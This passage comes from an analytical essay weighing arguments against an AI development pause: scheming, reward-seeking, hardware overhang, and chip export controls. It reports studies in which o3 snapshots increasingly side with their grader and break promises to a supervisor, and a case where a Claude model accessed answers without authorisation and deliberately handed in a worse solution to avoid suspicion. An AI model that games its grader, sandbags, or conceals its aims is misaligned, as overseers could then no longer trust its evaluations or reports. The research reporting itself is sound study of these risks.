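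Belrose and Pope discussed those tendencies in a 2024 post, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which answered a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith on "scheming", in which a model pretends to be aligned while it plans to gain power. According to a counting argument, a very wide range of aims would lead a model to scheme and score well, while only a few specific aims would make it score well honestly, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that a network trained on 992 examples of addition will fail to learn to add, because nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to the other hundred million or so possible problems. Since real networks do learn to add, Belrose and Pope concluded that the number of possible outcomes is no guide to which of them training favours.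 They also argued that an AI has no inner goal separate from its patterns of behaviour, and put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith replied that real networks' success shows only that training favours some kinds of solution, and that Belrose and Pope still had to show that it favours non-schemers. A schemer can pursue the same aim on new problems as on old ones, so scheming, unlike bad addition, would not be a failure to generalise.

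Carlsmith's reply seems right, and 0.1% seems overconfident in light of it. Belrose and Pope gave only brief reasons to think that training disfavours schemers, deferring the details to a future post. One reason was that scheming needs chains of if-then reasoning, which they thought would be hard to fit into a network that behaves like a collection of shallow ones. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length in text before they answer, which makes that obstacle much smaller. The dispute was still going in May 2026, when the post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* took up the same arguments again.

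In a comment under Byrnes's post, the alignment researcher Sam Marks raised a worry that applies even if the model isn't scheming. Marks accepted much of the white-box case, agreeing that developers control an AI's training far better than parents control a child's, that evolution is a misleading guide to many parts of the problem, and that gradient descent makes it harder for a model to hold on to thoughts that earn no reward. But Marks described a model that learns in pretraining that its raters have a thumbs-up button, which they then always press during later training when they are happy. Marks did not think it was obvious whether the model would come to value happy people or the pressed button, because the two should be about equally simple for a model that knows about both.

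Developers can often correct a mistaken target with a small change to training. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a program that was supposed to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to run right instead. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's 2024 post pointed out that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training rounds fixed this. That result fits well with Belrose's general view of training. The thumbs-up button is a harder case because the button is itself the reward, so no training example can reward the model for choosing happiness over it.

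### What human motives can show

Belrose also argued that the brain's reward system is a crude white-box method, because it changes the brain's connections directly. The reward signals must be simple enough for the genome to encode, yet they reliably give people empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. Belrose inferred that similarly simple rewards could align an AI at roughly human level, and added that developers already use much more sophisticated ones. Belrose expected the AI to have the obvious values, the ones a psychologist would ascribe to it after watching it in training.

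Many pessimists draw the opposite lesson from human history. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people invented contraception. Soares compared the optimists to someone who trains squirrels to reproduce and is reassured that they have not invented birth control, when the squirrels are not clever enough to do so. Pope rejected such analogies, as in the prize-winning essay on the sharp left turn, because gradient descent and evolution work through different causes. Belrose said that people are aligned with the values their own reward systems predictably produce, not with evolution, which is a narrower claim than Soares's comparison suggests.

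Byrnes, who studies human drives, thought the essay had mixed up two explanations of why people become kind. In one, evolution gives children drives that make them want to fit in and be kind. In the other, parents shape them with rewards. Byrnes mostly believes the first, and wrote that crediting parents with kind adults is almost as absurd as crediting them with adults' four-chambered hearts. He guessed that the drives behind compassion would take only hundreds of lines of code to describe, but nobody knows what those lines are, so their simplicity is not yet much use. A score based on adults' ratings captures adults' preferences, which are quite different from their innate drives.

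Marks added that people may learn to cooperate because they grow up among others of similar ability. AI systems will deal with many other AI systems, so the same process might teach them to care about one another rather than about people. Marks also noted that many people develop addictions, which looks a lot like acting directly on one's own reward system.

The human example shows that simple rewards can produce stable motives. It is much weaker evidence that designers can produce the motives they want, because nobody chose human motives in advance.

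The launch essay also argued that human values must be easy to learn, since children pick them up within a few years. Soares replied that nobody had ever doubted that an AI could work out what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Pope answered that the essay's argument was about caring. He argued that a network can easily learn human values and connect them to its decisions, so improving models should become aligned before they are capable enough to destroy civilisation.

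### Alignment and robustness

Belrose cited GPT-4 as evidence that alignment is easy, saying it seemed so well aligned that it was hard to imagine how it could be much better. The obvious counterexample was jailbreaks, prompts that manipulate a model into saying something harmful. Belrose said these showed weak robustness, not misalignment. The distinction relies on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which a human assistant is aligned if they are trying as hard as possible to do what their employer wants. Such an assistant can still make mistakes, and a skilled manipulator can still fool them.

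Belrose even thought too much robustness could be dangerous, because a model trained to resist manipulation might start to treat its users as adversaries. One example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming them.

The launch essay went further and called jailbreaks a method of controlling AI. This puzzled Marks, because if a developer wants a model never to produce racist text and a user can get it to do so with a little pressure, the developer has failed to align it, even if the attacker has succeeded. Another commenter defended the essay, arguing that a person has to carry out a jailbreak, so a human remains in control.

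Both have a point, because "alignment" can mean doing what developers want or doing what users want, and in a jailbreak the two conflict. Belrose's distinction is a good response to the fear that AI will escape everyone's control, but it does little to address worries about misuse, which the optimists' 1% estimate left out. GPT-4 was also a limited test of hidden aims, since it could do very little by itself. One commenter on Belrose's September essay thought GPT-4 lacked the internal structure that would make hidden goals a concern.

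### Systems that people cannot check

The hardest cases for the white-box argument are AI systems much more capable than the people who train them. Marks said optimism was reasonable for language models not much smarter than the smartest people, but was mainly concerned about far smarter systems deployed where people struggle to monitor them. Raters can then judge answers only by how good they look, so training may teach a model to hide its errors. Simplicity does not solve this problem, because the wrong behaviour earns a higher score.

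The launch essay proposed having each generation of controllable AI help control the next, apparently without limit. A commenter replied that this works only if each generation is properly aligned. Developers might achieve something weaker, such as guarding a model closely enough to get useful work from it, but they could not trust that model to supervise its successor. Marks agreed and called this probably the biggest point of disagreement with Pope and Belrose. Samin had expected weak systems to oversee other weak systems successfully, and so did not count their success as much evidence that they could oversee far stronger ones.

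Byrnes doubted that the most powerful future AI would be a language model, and asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay if that AI turned out to work differently. He expected something closer to a brain, which keeps learning as it thinks. People can have a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, so he thought the argument about murder plots must fail for at least some learning systems.

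Belrose insisted that the argument applied to any AI that developers align by changing its weights directly, not only to language models. Researchers could test an AI that keeps learning, Belrose said, by letting it learn in different environments and observing the results. Belrose also saw no reason to expect a human reward system to erase every secret desire. That is a fair answer about people, but Belrose thereby concedes that a system can update a network's connections directly and still leave secrets in it.

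### Testing whether training removes the wrong aims

Marks's thumbs-up button was a thought experiment in 2023. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested something very similar in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wanted to know whether a model was following its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, or the people it was supposed to serve.

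They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model scores well by doing something its developers did not intend. Meinke (2026), a co-author of the study, explains the difference with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeker, though, may behave perfectly. It might notice that it could cheat on a coding task, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work honestly.

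Observers can't normally tell such a model from an aligned one, because the two behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what people want. Højmark and colleagues told them apart by changing the model's beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents said the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so that the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

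Both copies then wrote code. The measure is the difference between two rates:

R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A)

Here R is how often the model does A. A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers mostly report the difference in log-odds, so that very common and very rare habits can be compared. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

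They then applied it to snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken during a run of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the snapshots on average sided more with the grader as training went on. When the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

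In a further test, about honesty, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
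|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the columns matters more than any single figure, because both sets of documents made the early snapshot break fewer promises than before, probably because they brought up honesty. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late snapshot kept its promise nine times out of ten when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and its developers could easily have mistaken this for good character.

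This result counts most directly against the premise that unintended aims earn no reward and therefore disappear, because attending to the grader earns a lot. It doesn't count against the premise that gradient descent reaches everything in the network. If anything, it shows how effective that reach is, since training strengthened a tendency that nobody had asked for. Højmark and colleagues also explain why more training may not help. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores highly, so training has nothing to penalise. If developers train against a bad action, the model may learn only that graders dislike it in that setting.

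The honesty test also bears on Pope's claim that a model that learns human values will connect them to its decisions. When the late snapshot believed that the grader rewarded completing the task, it usually broke its promise, even when it acknowledged in its written reasoning that doing so conflicted with its developers' wishes. In at least one kind of scenario, then, the model showed the gap between knowing and caring that Soares had described.

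Optimists could reply to the study in several ways. The snapshots had no safety training, the trend varied between tests, and most of the tests were about coding. A model that wants its grader's approval may have no plans against anyone, and the measure can't distinguish it from a model that seeks approval as a means to some later goal. Optimists could even argue that a model so eager for approval is easy to control, as long as someone controls the grader. But the researchers point out that nothing makes such a model follow its developers' wishes when the grader is absent or easy to fool. A reward-seeker may also score well on alignment tests, so good results after safety training would not prove that the training had worked.

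Højmark and colleagues also collect findings that are closer to the secret plots Belrose expected training to remove. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes how the model once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, including in episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

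Finding those signs required access to the model's internals, which supports Belrose's contrast with the human brain. An employer cannot look inside an employee's head for thoughts about the next performance review. Researchers also used this access to show that such thoughts can be useful to a model. Claude Fable 5's hidden reasoning about graders grew as it trained. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represents the grader, the model earned less reward in training, so gradient descent would tend to preserve that pattern.

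vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automated grading. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course and covered a single family of models, so it can't overturn the larger study. But it suggests that this kind of training does not automatically produce reward-seeking, so Belrose could still be right that developers can get the motives they want.

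Part of the difference may come from the amount and variety of reinforcement learning a model gets. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explain why variety might matter. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, while a trick that suits one task helps only with that task. In the model, even a tendency that starts out very rare can become dominant if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as reward-seeking.

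This complicates Belrose's premise about simplicity, because one rule that works on every task may be simpler than a separate good habit for each. A preference for simple solutions could therefore favour the reward-seeker. Still, the framework is meant to help developers find the cause of a bad trait and change their training accordingly. If that works, it will be a good example of the feedback loop that Belrose wanted researchers to keep.

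### Why easy control might not be enough

One of Byrnes's main reasons for pessimism was that people may fail to use even an easy solution, and this would still be a concern if the white-box argument were entirely correct. Some will trust safeguards that don't work. Others may come to think it unethical to build only obedient machines with no aspirations of their own, and a few would welcome AI as humanity's successor. He expected the world to contain both well-supervised AI systems and ones that ruthlessly seek power, and did not think the well-supervised ones would necessarily win.

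A pause is supposed to give researchers more time to learn how to control AI and to restrain careless developers. If control is technically easy, researchers need less extra time, which strengthens Belrose's case against a moratorium. But somebody would still have to make careless developers use the methods that work, which is a reason for testing duties and liability even if Belrose and Pope are right about gradient descent.

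## The claim that hardware progress would make the end of a pause dangerous

Belrose's second objection to a pause is that ending it would be dangerous. A pause would stop large training runs, but engineers would keep designing better chips and factories would keep making them, so the same money would buy more computing power each year. The computing power that developers could not use to train stronger models during the pause is called a hardware overhang. When the pause ended, developers could use all of it at once, and AI capability would jump. Researchers would then have an AI far stronger than any they had tested and little time to correct its faults.

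Scott Alexander explained the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten by separating the two things that make AI better, algorithms and hardware. He thought a pause would slow the search for better algorithms slightly, because researchers would have fewer big models to try ideas on, but would not slow hardware progress at all.

### Why sudden progress worried Belrose

A hardware overhang matters so much to Belrose because Belrose thinks fast takeoffs carry almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested AIs to help align a slightly stronger successor. After a sudden jump, the new AI may be smarter than its makers and all their trusted AIs combined. Belrose treats suddenness as a matter of degree, and thinks even "kinda discontinuous" progress is much riskier than smooth progress.

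*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* cites pessimists in support. Nate Soares compared building a safe AI to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first sufficiently-critical try". But they expect a critical first try whether or not anyone pauses. Belrose's argument therefore also depends on the premise that progress will be gradual if nobody interferes, which they would reject.

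Belrose gave two main reasons for this. The first is that a network's capabilities grow as a power law in the computing power used to train it, so returns diminish sharply. For example, if a model's error were proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power, 16 times the computing power would reduce the error by about 13%, and 256 times by about 24%. Diminishing returns make gradual progress plausible, but they also make an overhang less frightening, because they apply to the stored computing power too. Belrose can still argue that ten years of modest improvements would be dangerous if they arrived in a single training run.

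The second reason is a re-analysis of "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. It found that these abilities improve gradually and predictably under a suitable measure. For example, if a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step task rises from 70% to 95%, its chance of completing the whole task rises from about 3% to 60%. Gradual progress can therefore look sudden when only completed tasks are counted. For safety, the completion rate may matter more than the success rate on each step, because a hacking attempt also fails unless every step works.

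Progress since 2023 has been faster than before, but without the kind of leap that Belrose feared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the pace of progress roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, and was steady before and after.

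Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI that helps with AI research, which could keep accelerating. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined that possibility with unusual access to the company. METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Belrose's premise has held up fairly well so far, but it may not hold once AI does most of the research.

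### How large the jump would be

Belrose used the trend in price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, which doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. After t years of pause, the gain is

2^(t/2.5)

A ten-year pause would allow four doublings, a 16-fold gain, and a twenty-year pause would allow eight, a 256-fold gain. But these are very long pauses. The gain would be about 1.7-fold over two years, and only about 1.15-fold over the six months that the open letter requested.

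Better algorithms could add much more. Researchers measure this kind of progress by how much less computing power developers need to reach the same capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks of different years on a single scale and estimated gains of about sixfold a year. What happens to that rate during a pause matters more than anything chips do:

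| Algorithmic progress during a two-year pause | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at sixfold a year | 36 times | 1.7 times | about 63 times |
| Continues at half the exponential rate | 6 times | 1.7 times | about 10 times |
| Stops | none | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

At half the exponential rate, the yearly gain is a factor of √6, or about 2.4. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that developers spend the same amount on their largest training run before and after the pause, that price-performance continues on its old trend, and that the two kinds of gain multiply. It also assumes that ideas tested in small experiments work at full scale and that developers can use every improvement on the first day.

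Belrose's essay focuses on hardware, which accounts for the smaller part of the jump unless algorithmic progress nearly stops. In the first case, also banning chip development would reduce the jump only from 63 times to 36 times. Halting algorithmic research would reduce it far more, but governments would find that much harder to enforce because some of the research needs only a few people and modest computers.

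The result also depends on what the pause forbids. The open letter called for a limit on capability, with no training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Under such a limit, developers would have to save their better algorithms, along with their hardware, until the pause ended. Most participants in the September debate had in mind a limit on computing power instead. Developers could then use a better algorithm immediately in a training run of the permitted size, so capability would keep rising during the pause and less of the increase would come at the end.

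In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) explains that many algorithmic innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run that uses 100,000 times as much computing power. Researchers under a cap might overlook such a technique, which would slow progress. But if they found it, much of its benefit would appear only when the cap was lifted, and the size of that benefit would be hard to predict from small experiments.

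### Hardware and algorithms in 2026

"Computing power is growing" can refer to several quantities, which have grown at very different rates.

| Quantity | What it measures | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Computing power that a dollar buys | About 1.3 times a year, on the 2006–2021 trend that Belrose used |
| Chips sold | Combined computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter | About 2.5 times a year since 2024 |
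| Total capacity | Combined computing power of all AI chips in the world | About 2.6 times in one year |

The figure for chips sold comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI researcher Josh You in October 2026. Sales grew even faster in 2023, roughly sixfold a year, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The estimate for total capacity comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The 4.6× is the growth in capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips.

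Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* provides cost data for a rough check on price-performance. It values Nvidia's A100 chip at $12,000 and its successor, the H100, at $25,000, and counts an A100 as slightly less than a third of an H100. The H100 therefore delivered about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar after a little over two years, somewhat slower than Belrose's trend. Google's chips improved much faster. By the same data, its TPU v6e gives five to six times as much computing power per dollar as the TPU v4, which came out about three years earlier. Belrose's doubling time is a reasonable figure to use, although the rate of improvement varies a lot between chips.

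If a dollar buys only about 1.3 times as much computing power each year while the total sold grows 2.5 times, most of the growth must come from higher spending. Belrose's calculation leaves out this increase in spending. Whether it would add to the overhang depends on why companies buy chips. A pause would reduce their orders if they bought chips only for large training runs, but they also need chips to run the models they already have. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

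Few chips would sit idle during a pause. They would earn money by running existing models, and their owners could switch them to training when the pause ended. If total capacity kept growing at 2.6 times a year, it would be nearly seven times as large after two years, compared with 1.7 times from cheaper chips alone. Developers could also bid for chips that others now use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top labs use only part of the world's supply. Capacity would probably grow less than sevenfold in a real pause, because the promise of stronger models attracts much of the investment. Even so, the hardware part of Belrose's argument looks stronger in 2026 than the 2023 calculation implied.

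Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so a limit set in 2023 at five times GPT-4's training compute would have allowed these far more capable models.

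Even so, Anthropic might not have been able to build them under such a limit. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers use it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. More hardware during a pause could therefore speed up algorithmic progress too, unless the rules restricted experiments.

The sixfold estimate is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares earlier work, which found about threefold algorithmic progress a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, with its own estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Over two years, the threefold rate compounds to 9-fold and the sixtyfold rate to 3,600-fold. The higher figures describe how quickly developers find ways to match an existing capability with less compute. This is easier than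 reaching a new capability, partly because later developers can learn from the first model to reach it. The higher figures are therefore a poor guide to the jump at the frontier after a pause.

### When a pause creates an overhang

Zach Stein-Perlman, who took part in the September debate, doubted that a pause would always lead to a jump in progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out his two conditions, which must both hold for a limit on training to cause rapid progress later. First, governments must lift the limit suddenly or developers must find a way round it. Second, developers must be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limit.

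He describes two extremes for how a lab might catch up after a two-year pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the lab soon returns to it. In the other, the lab resumes at its old pace and stays two years behind. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, computing power alone would not let developers catch up.

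Labs would be unlikely to catch up fully after a pause. They learn from each large training run how to do the next one, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better after one of 10^27. Stronger models also help with research, bring in revenue, and attract investors and staff, and a pause would interrupt all of this.

Critics often say that a pause both causes a jump when it ends and makes careful developers lose their lead, but these harms trade off against each other. If a lab catches up quickly after a pause, it regains most of its lead, and if it resumes at the old rate, there is no jump. Between these extremes, both harms can occur, but each is smaller than it would be alone.

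One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* on LessWrong thought the danger could be greater than Stein-Perlman allowed. The reader argued that labs have little reason to look for radically more efficient methods while they expect more computing power every year. If computing power were capped, they would look harder, and some of the methods they found might work even better on large computers later. Stein-Perlman doubted that labs were neglecting such valuable ideas, but he was not confident and said evidence from people at major labs would change his mind.

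The post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for a technology that stalled while its inputs kept improving and then jumped back to its old trend, and found no clear case. Land speed records partly fit, but the rapid progress did not last, and few people had put much effort into them. The lack of a precedent is only weak evidence against an AI overhang, since governments have rarely halted a technology whose main input was improving so fast. The training halts of 2026 don't test the idea, because on Belrose's trend hardware improves by only about 3% during a six-week delay.

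Even where an overhang exists, it may not make a pause harmful overall. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, drafted in August 2023, objects that people often fail to say whether they think an overhang makes pausing harmful or merely less helpful than it seems. Belrose makes the stronger claim, which is true only if the jump does more harm than the extra time does good. Stein-Perlman told Belrose that he would accept a small overhang in exchange for moderate extra time. He was more pessimistic about alignment than Belrose, and thought research on existing models would be more useful for aligning powerful ones.

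### Lifting a pause gradually

One possible remedy is to raise the limit in steps. Belrose agreed that the size of the overhang depends on how fast the pause ends, but argued that a phase-out cannot fully solve the problem, because the hardware that developers may legally use would still improve faster than if nobody had paused.

How much faster depends on the schedule. If a pause lasts T years and developers make up all the lost ground over the next D years, progress during the phase-out runs at

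1 + T/D

times its normal exponential rate. A two-year pause followed by a four-year phase-out gives 1.5 times the normal rate. For a loose comparison, the 2024 speed-up in Epoch's index, which involved no pause, made progress 1.9 times as fast. Belrose's reply also assumes that developers must eventually make up all the lost ground. A government could let the limit rise at the old rate and leave AI two years behind where it would have been, in which case progress never runs faster than normal.

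Belrose's better argument was about politics. Belrose predicted that the end of a pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research, and that governments would face pressure to lift the pause all at once as countries outside it caught up. A plan that is safe only with a careful phase-out is fragile if nobody can guarantee one. Stein-Perlman thought a sudden reversal was plausible but far from inevitable, and listed possible causes, such as a fixed expiry date, a court ruling, or alarm about a foreign rival.

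A commenter on Belrose's essay objected that a pause could be a stop-gap before stronger regulation. Belrose answered that this and a temporary pause "really seem like the same thing to me". But the difference matters a great deal for an overhang, because if licences or safety tests replace the ban, there doesn't have to be a day when every developer can start a huge training run.

By 2026, people who wanted slower progress were proposing limits that avoid a stop and restart. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends caps that rise over time, or taxes whose rate governments can change, and warns that pausing and restarting too early may leave no extra time when it matters most. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training.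 This rule directly addresses the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which a limit on the size of training runs might miss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to Kaplan, labs would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Better algorithms and more computing power both lower the loss, so such a limit would cover both sources of the jump. But pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that labs would put more effort into that stage, so models could still gain some capability without crossing the limit.

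### Including hardware or keeping the limit

A pause could also cover chip development. Belrose thought this would be much harder politically, because games, science and ordinary business use the same kinds of chips. Including chip development would help most in a long pause, where it would prevent the factor of 16 that otherwise builds up over ten years. In a short pause it would achieve little unless governments also limited how many existing chips companies could buy, since total capacity can grow without new designs. Stein-Perlman noted that the overhang argument clearly does not apply to some other ways of slowing AI, such as making computing power more expensive.

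The overhang is harmless if governments never lift the limit and nobody can evade it. But a fixed limit on computing power allows stronger models every year as algorithms improve. To hold capability steady against sixfold yearly gains, governments would have to divide the limit by six each year. A limit that started at 10^26 operations would fall to 10^20 in less than eight years. Stein-Perlman points out that training runs of that size are much harder to monitor than the largest ones.

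Better hardware poses a further problem because it makes existing models more useful even if nobody trains a new one. Belrose noted in 2023 that language models do much better when they can try many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and that cheaper computing makes this affordable. One of Stein-Perlman's readers guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. If so, the chips used to train GPT-4 could later run more than a thousand copies of it, and a limit on training would not reduce that number.

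## The claim that a pause would move AI work to other countries and hidden labs

Belrose's third objection is that only some developers would obey a pause. The others would carry on in secret, or in countries that had not agreed to stop, and they would tend to be the ones who cared least about safety.

No state has imposed a pause on AI development, so all the evidence on this prediction is indirect. The closest thing to a test is the American effort to keep advanced chips from Chinese AI companies. Participants in the September debate envisioned a pause that included similar export bans against countries that stayed out, so the chip controls give some idea of how that part of the plan would work, but not of what happens when a country stops its own labs.

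### Why Belrose expected a partial pause

Belrose's ideal pause is a binding treaty signed by every government that could build powerful AI. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* gives several reasons not to expect one. Each country could gain a great deal, economically and militarily, by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. Supporters would have to persuade every government, perhaps within three to ten years, that alignment is as hard as pessimists think, and the public in some countries, notably China, is very hopeful about AI. More countries might also have to sign over time, because a pause among the leaders would give others a reason to start. Belrose also feared that enforcing a worldwide ban could lead to tyranny. The predictions about hidden labs, however, concern a partial pause, which Belrose thought more likely than a worldwide one.

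*Against an AI Research Moratorium*, a reply to the six-month proposal, makes the same argument as Belrose. It points out that each competing group can join a moratorium, refuse openly, or claim to have joined and carry on in secret. Groups that join honestly lose power to those that cheat, so the post predicts "a covert arms race".

David Manheim agreed with much of this. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), he wrote that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, and that a halt by one company or country would favour "the least responsible actors". He wanted a multilateral agreement. To reach one, he called on every country to immediately pass a law that, from 2025, would ban training or using any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it.

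Manheim therefore called the temporary, partial pause that Belrose argued against a straw man. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does not ensure that a global agreement will follow, and asked whether Manheim's plan would be worse than no pause if no agreement followed. The question is a particularly good one for Manheim's law, because a country that passed it would have had to stop in 2025 whether or not its rivals did. Some supporters of a pause did favour weaker measures. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI called even a voluntary, temporary moratorium an obviously good idea, though not enough.

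### Hidden labs and rented computers

The first likely consequence on Belrose's list is illegal labs that would operate inside the pausing countries but rent computers abroad to avoid detection.

Chinese companies have similarly used foreign computers to get round American chip controls. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Other Chinese AI companies may have bought the chips outright. Quartz (2026) describes questions about whether they used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the required licences.

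The United States has tried to close both routes. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued new guidance. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), it confirmed that a licence requirement for advanced chips, dating from November 2023, covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate.

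A rule on renting computing power followed on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but exempts many American-owned customers from this requirement.

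Moonshot thinks the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if the rule is strictly applied and it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case forecast made when the rule was a week old, and BIS may still grant licences. The same outlet reported that Asian data centres were already looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that Malaysia planned to warn data centres about blacklisted companies.

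Belrose was right that computing power crosses borders easily, and the United States did not restrict renting it until three years after the 2023 requirement. However, none of these Chinese companies was hiding from its own government. An illegal lab in California would have to hide its staff, payments and products from authorities who were looking for it. The November rule also gives the United States some control over foreign data centres, because their operators want American chips. If the United States led a pause, it could use that control to restrict the hardware that Belrose expected illegal labs to rent.

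Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that withholding chips from China would slow it down a little, but that China's own chips would eventually be good enough.

### Whether enforcement weakens with time

Belrose expected a pause to become harder to enforce because training hardware keeps getting cheaper and smaller. Gerald Monroe, a commenter who opposed a pause, gave one of the better reasons to think enforcement could work, at least for a while. Monroe argued that very capable AI needs so much hardware that it can run only in large data centres. Governments could record the location of every cluster of 10,000 or more top chips, or detect clusters by their heat and power use. They could then audit what each cluster runs and who pays for it. Monroe thought these measures would hardly slow progress.

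Monroe was thinking about how to contain an escaped AI, but inspectors could use the same records to find a forbidden training run. As algorithms improved, though, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters.

American chip controls have weakened at times, mostly because officials changed the policy rather than because the hardware became too small to find. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had set licensing requirements for chips worldwide. Quartz links that decision to the opening for overseas subsidiaries. In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials had refused such licences by default, but would now judge each application separately if the exporter met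 strict conditions.

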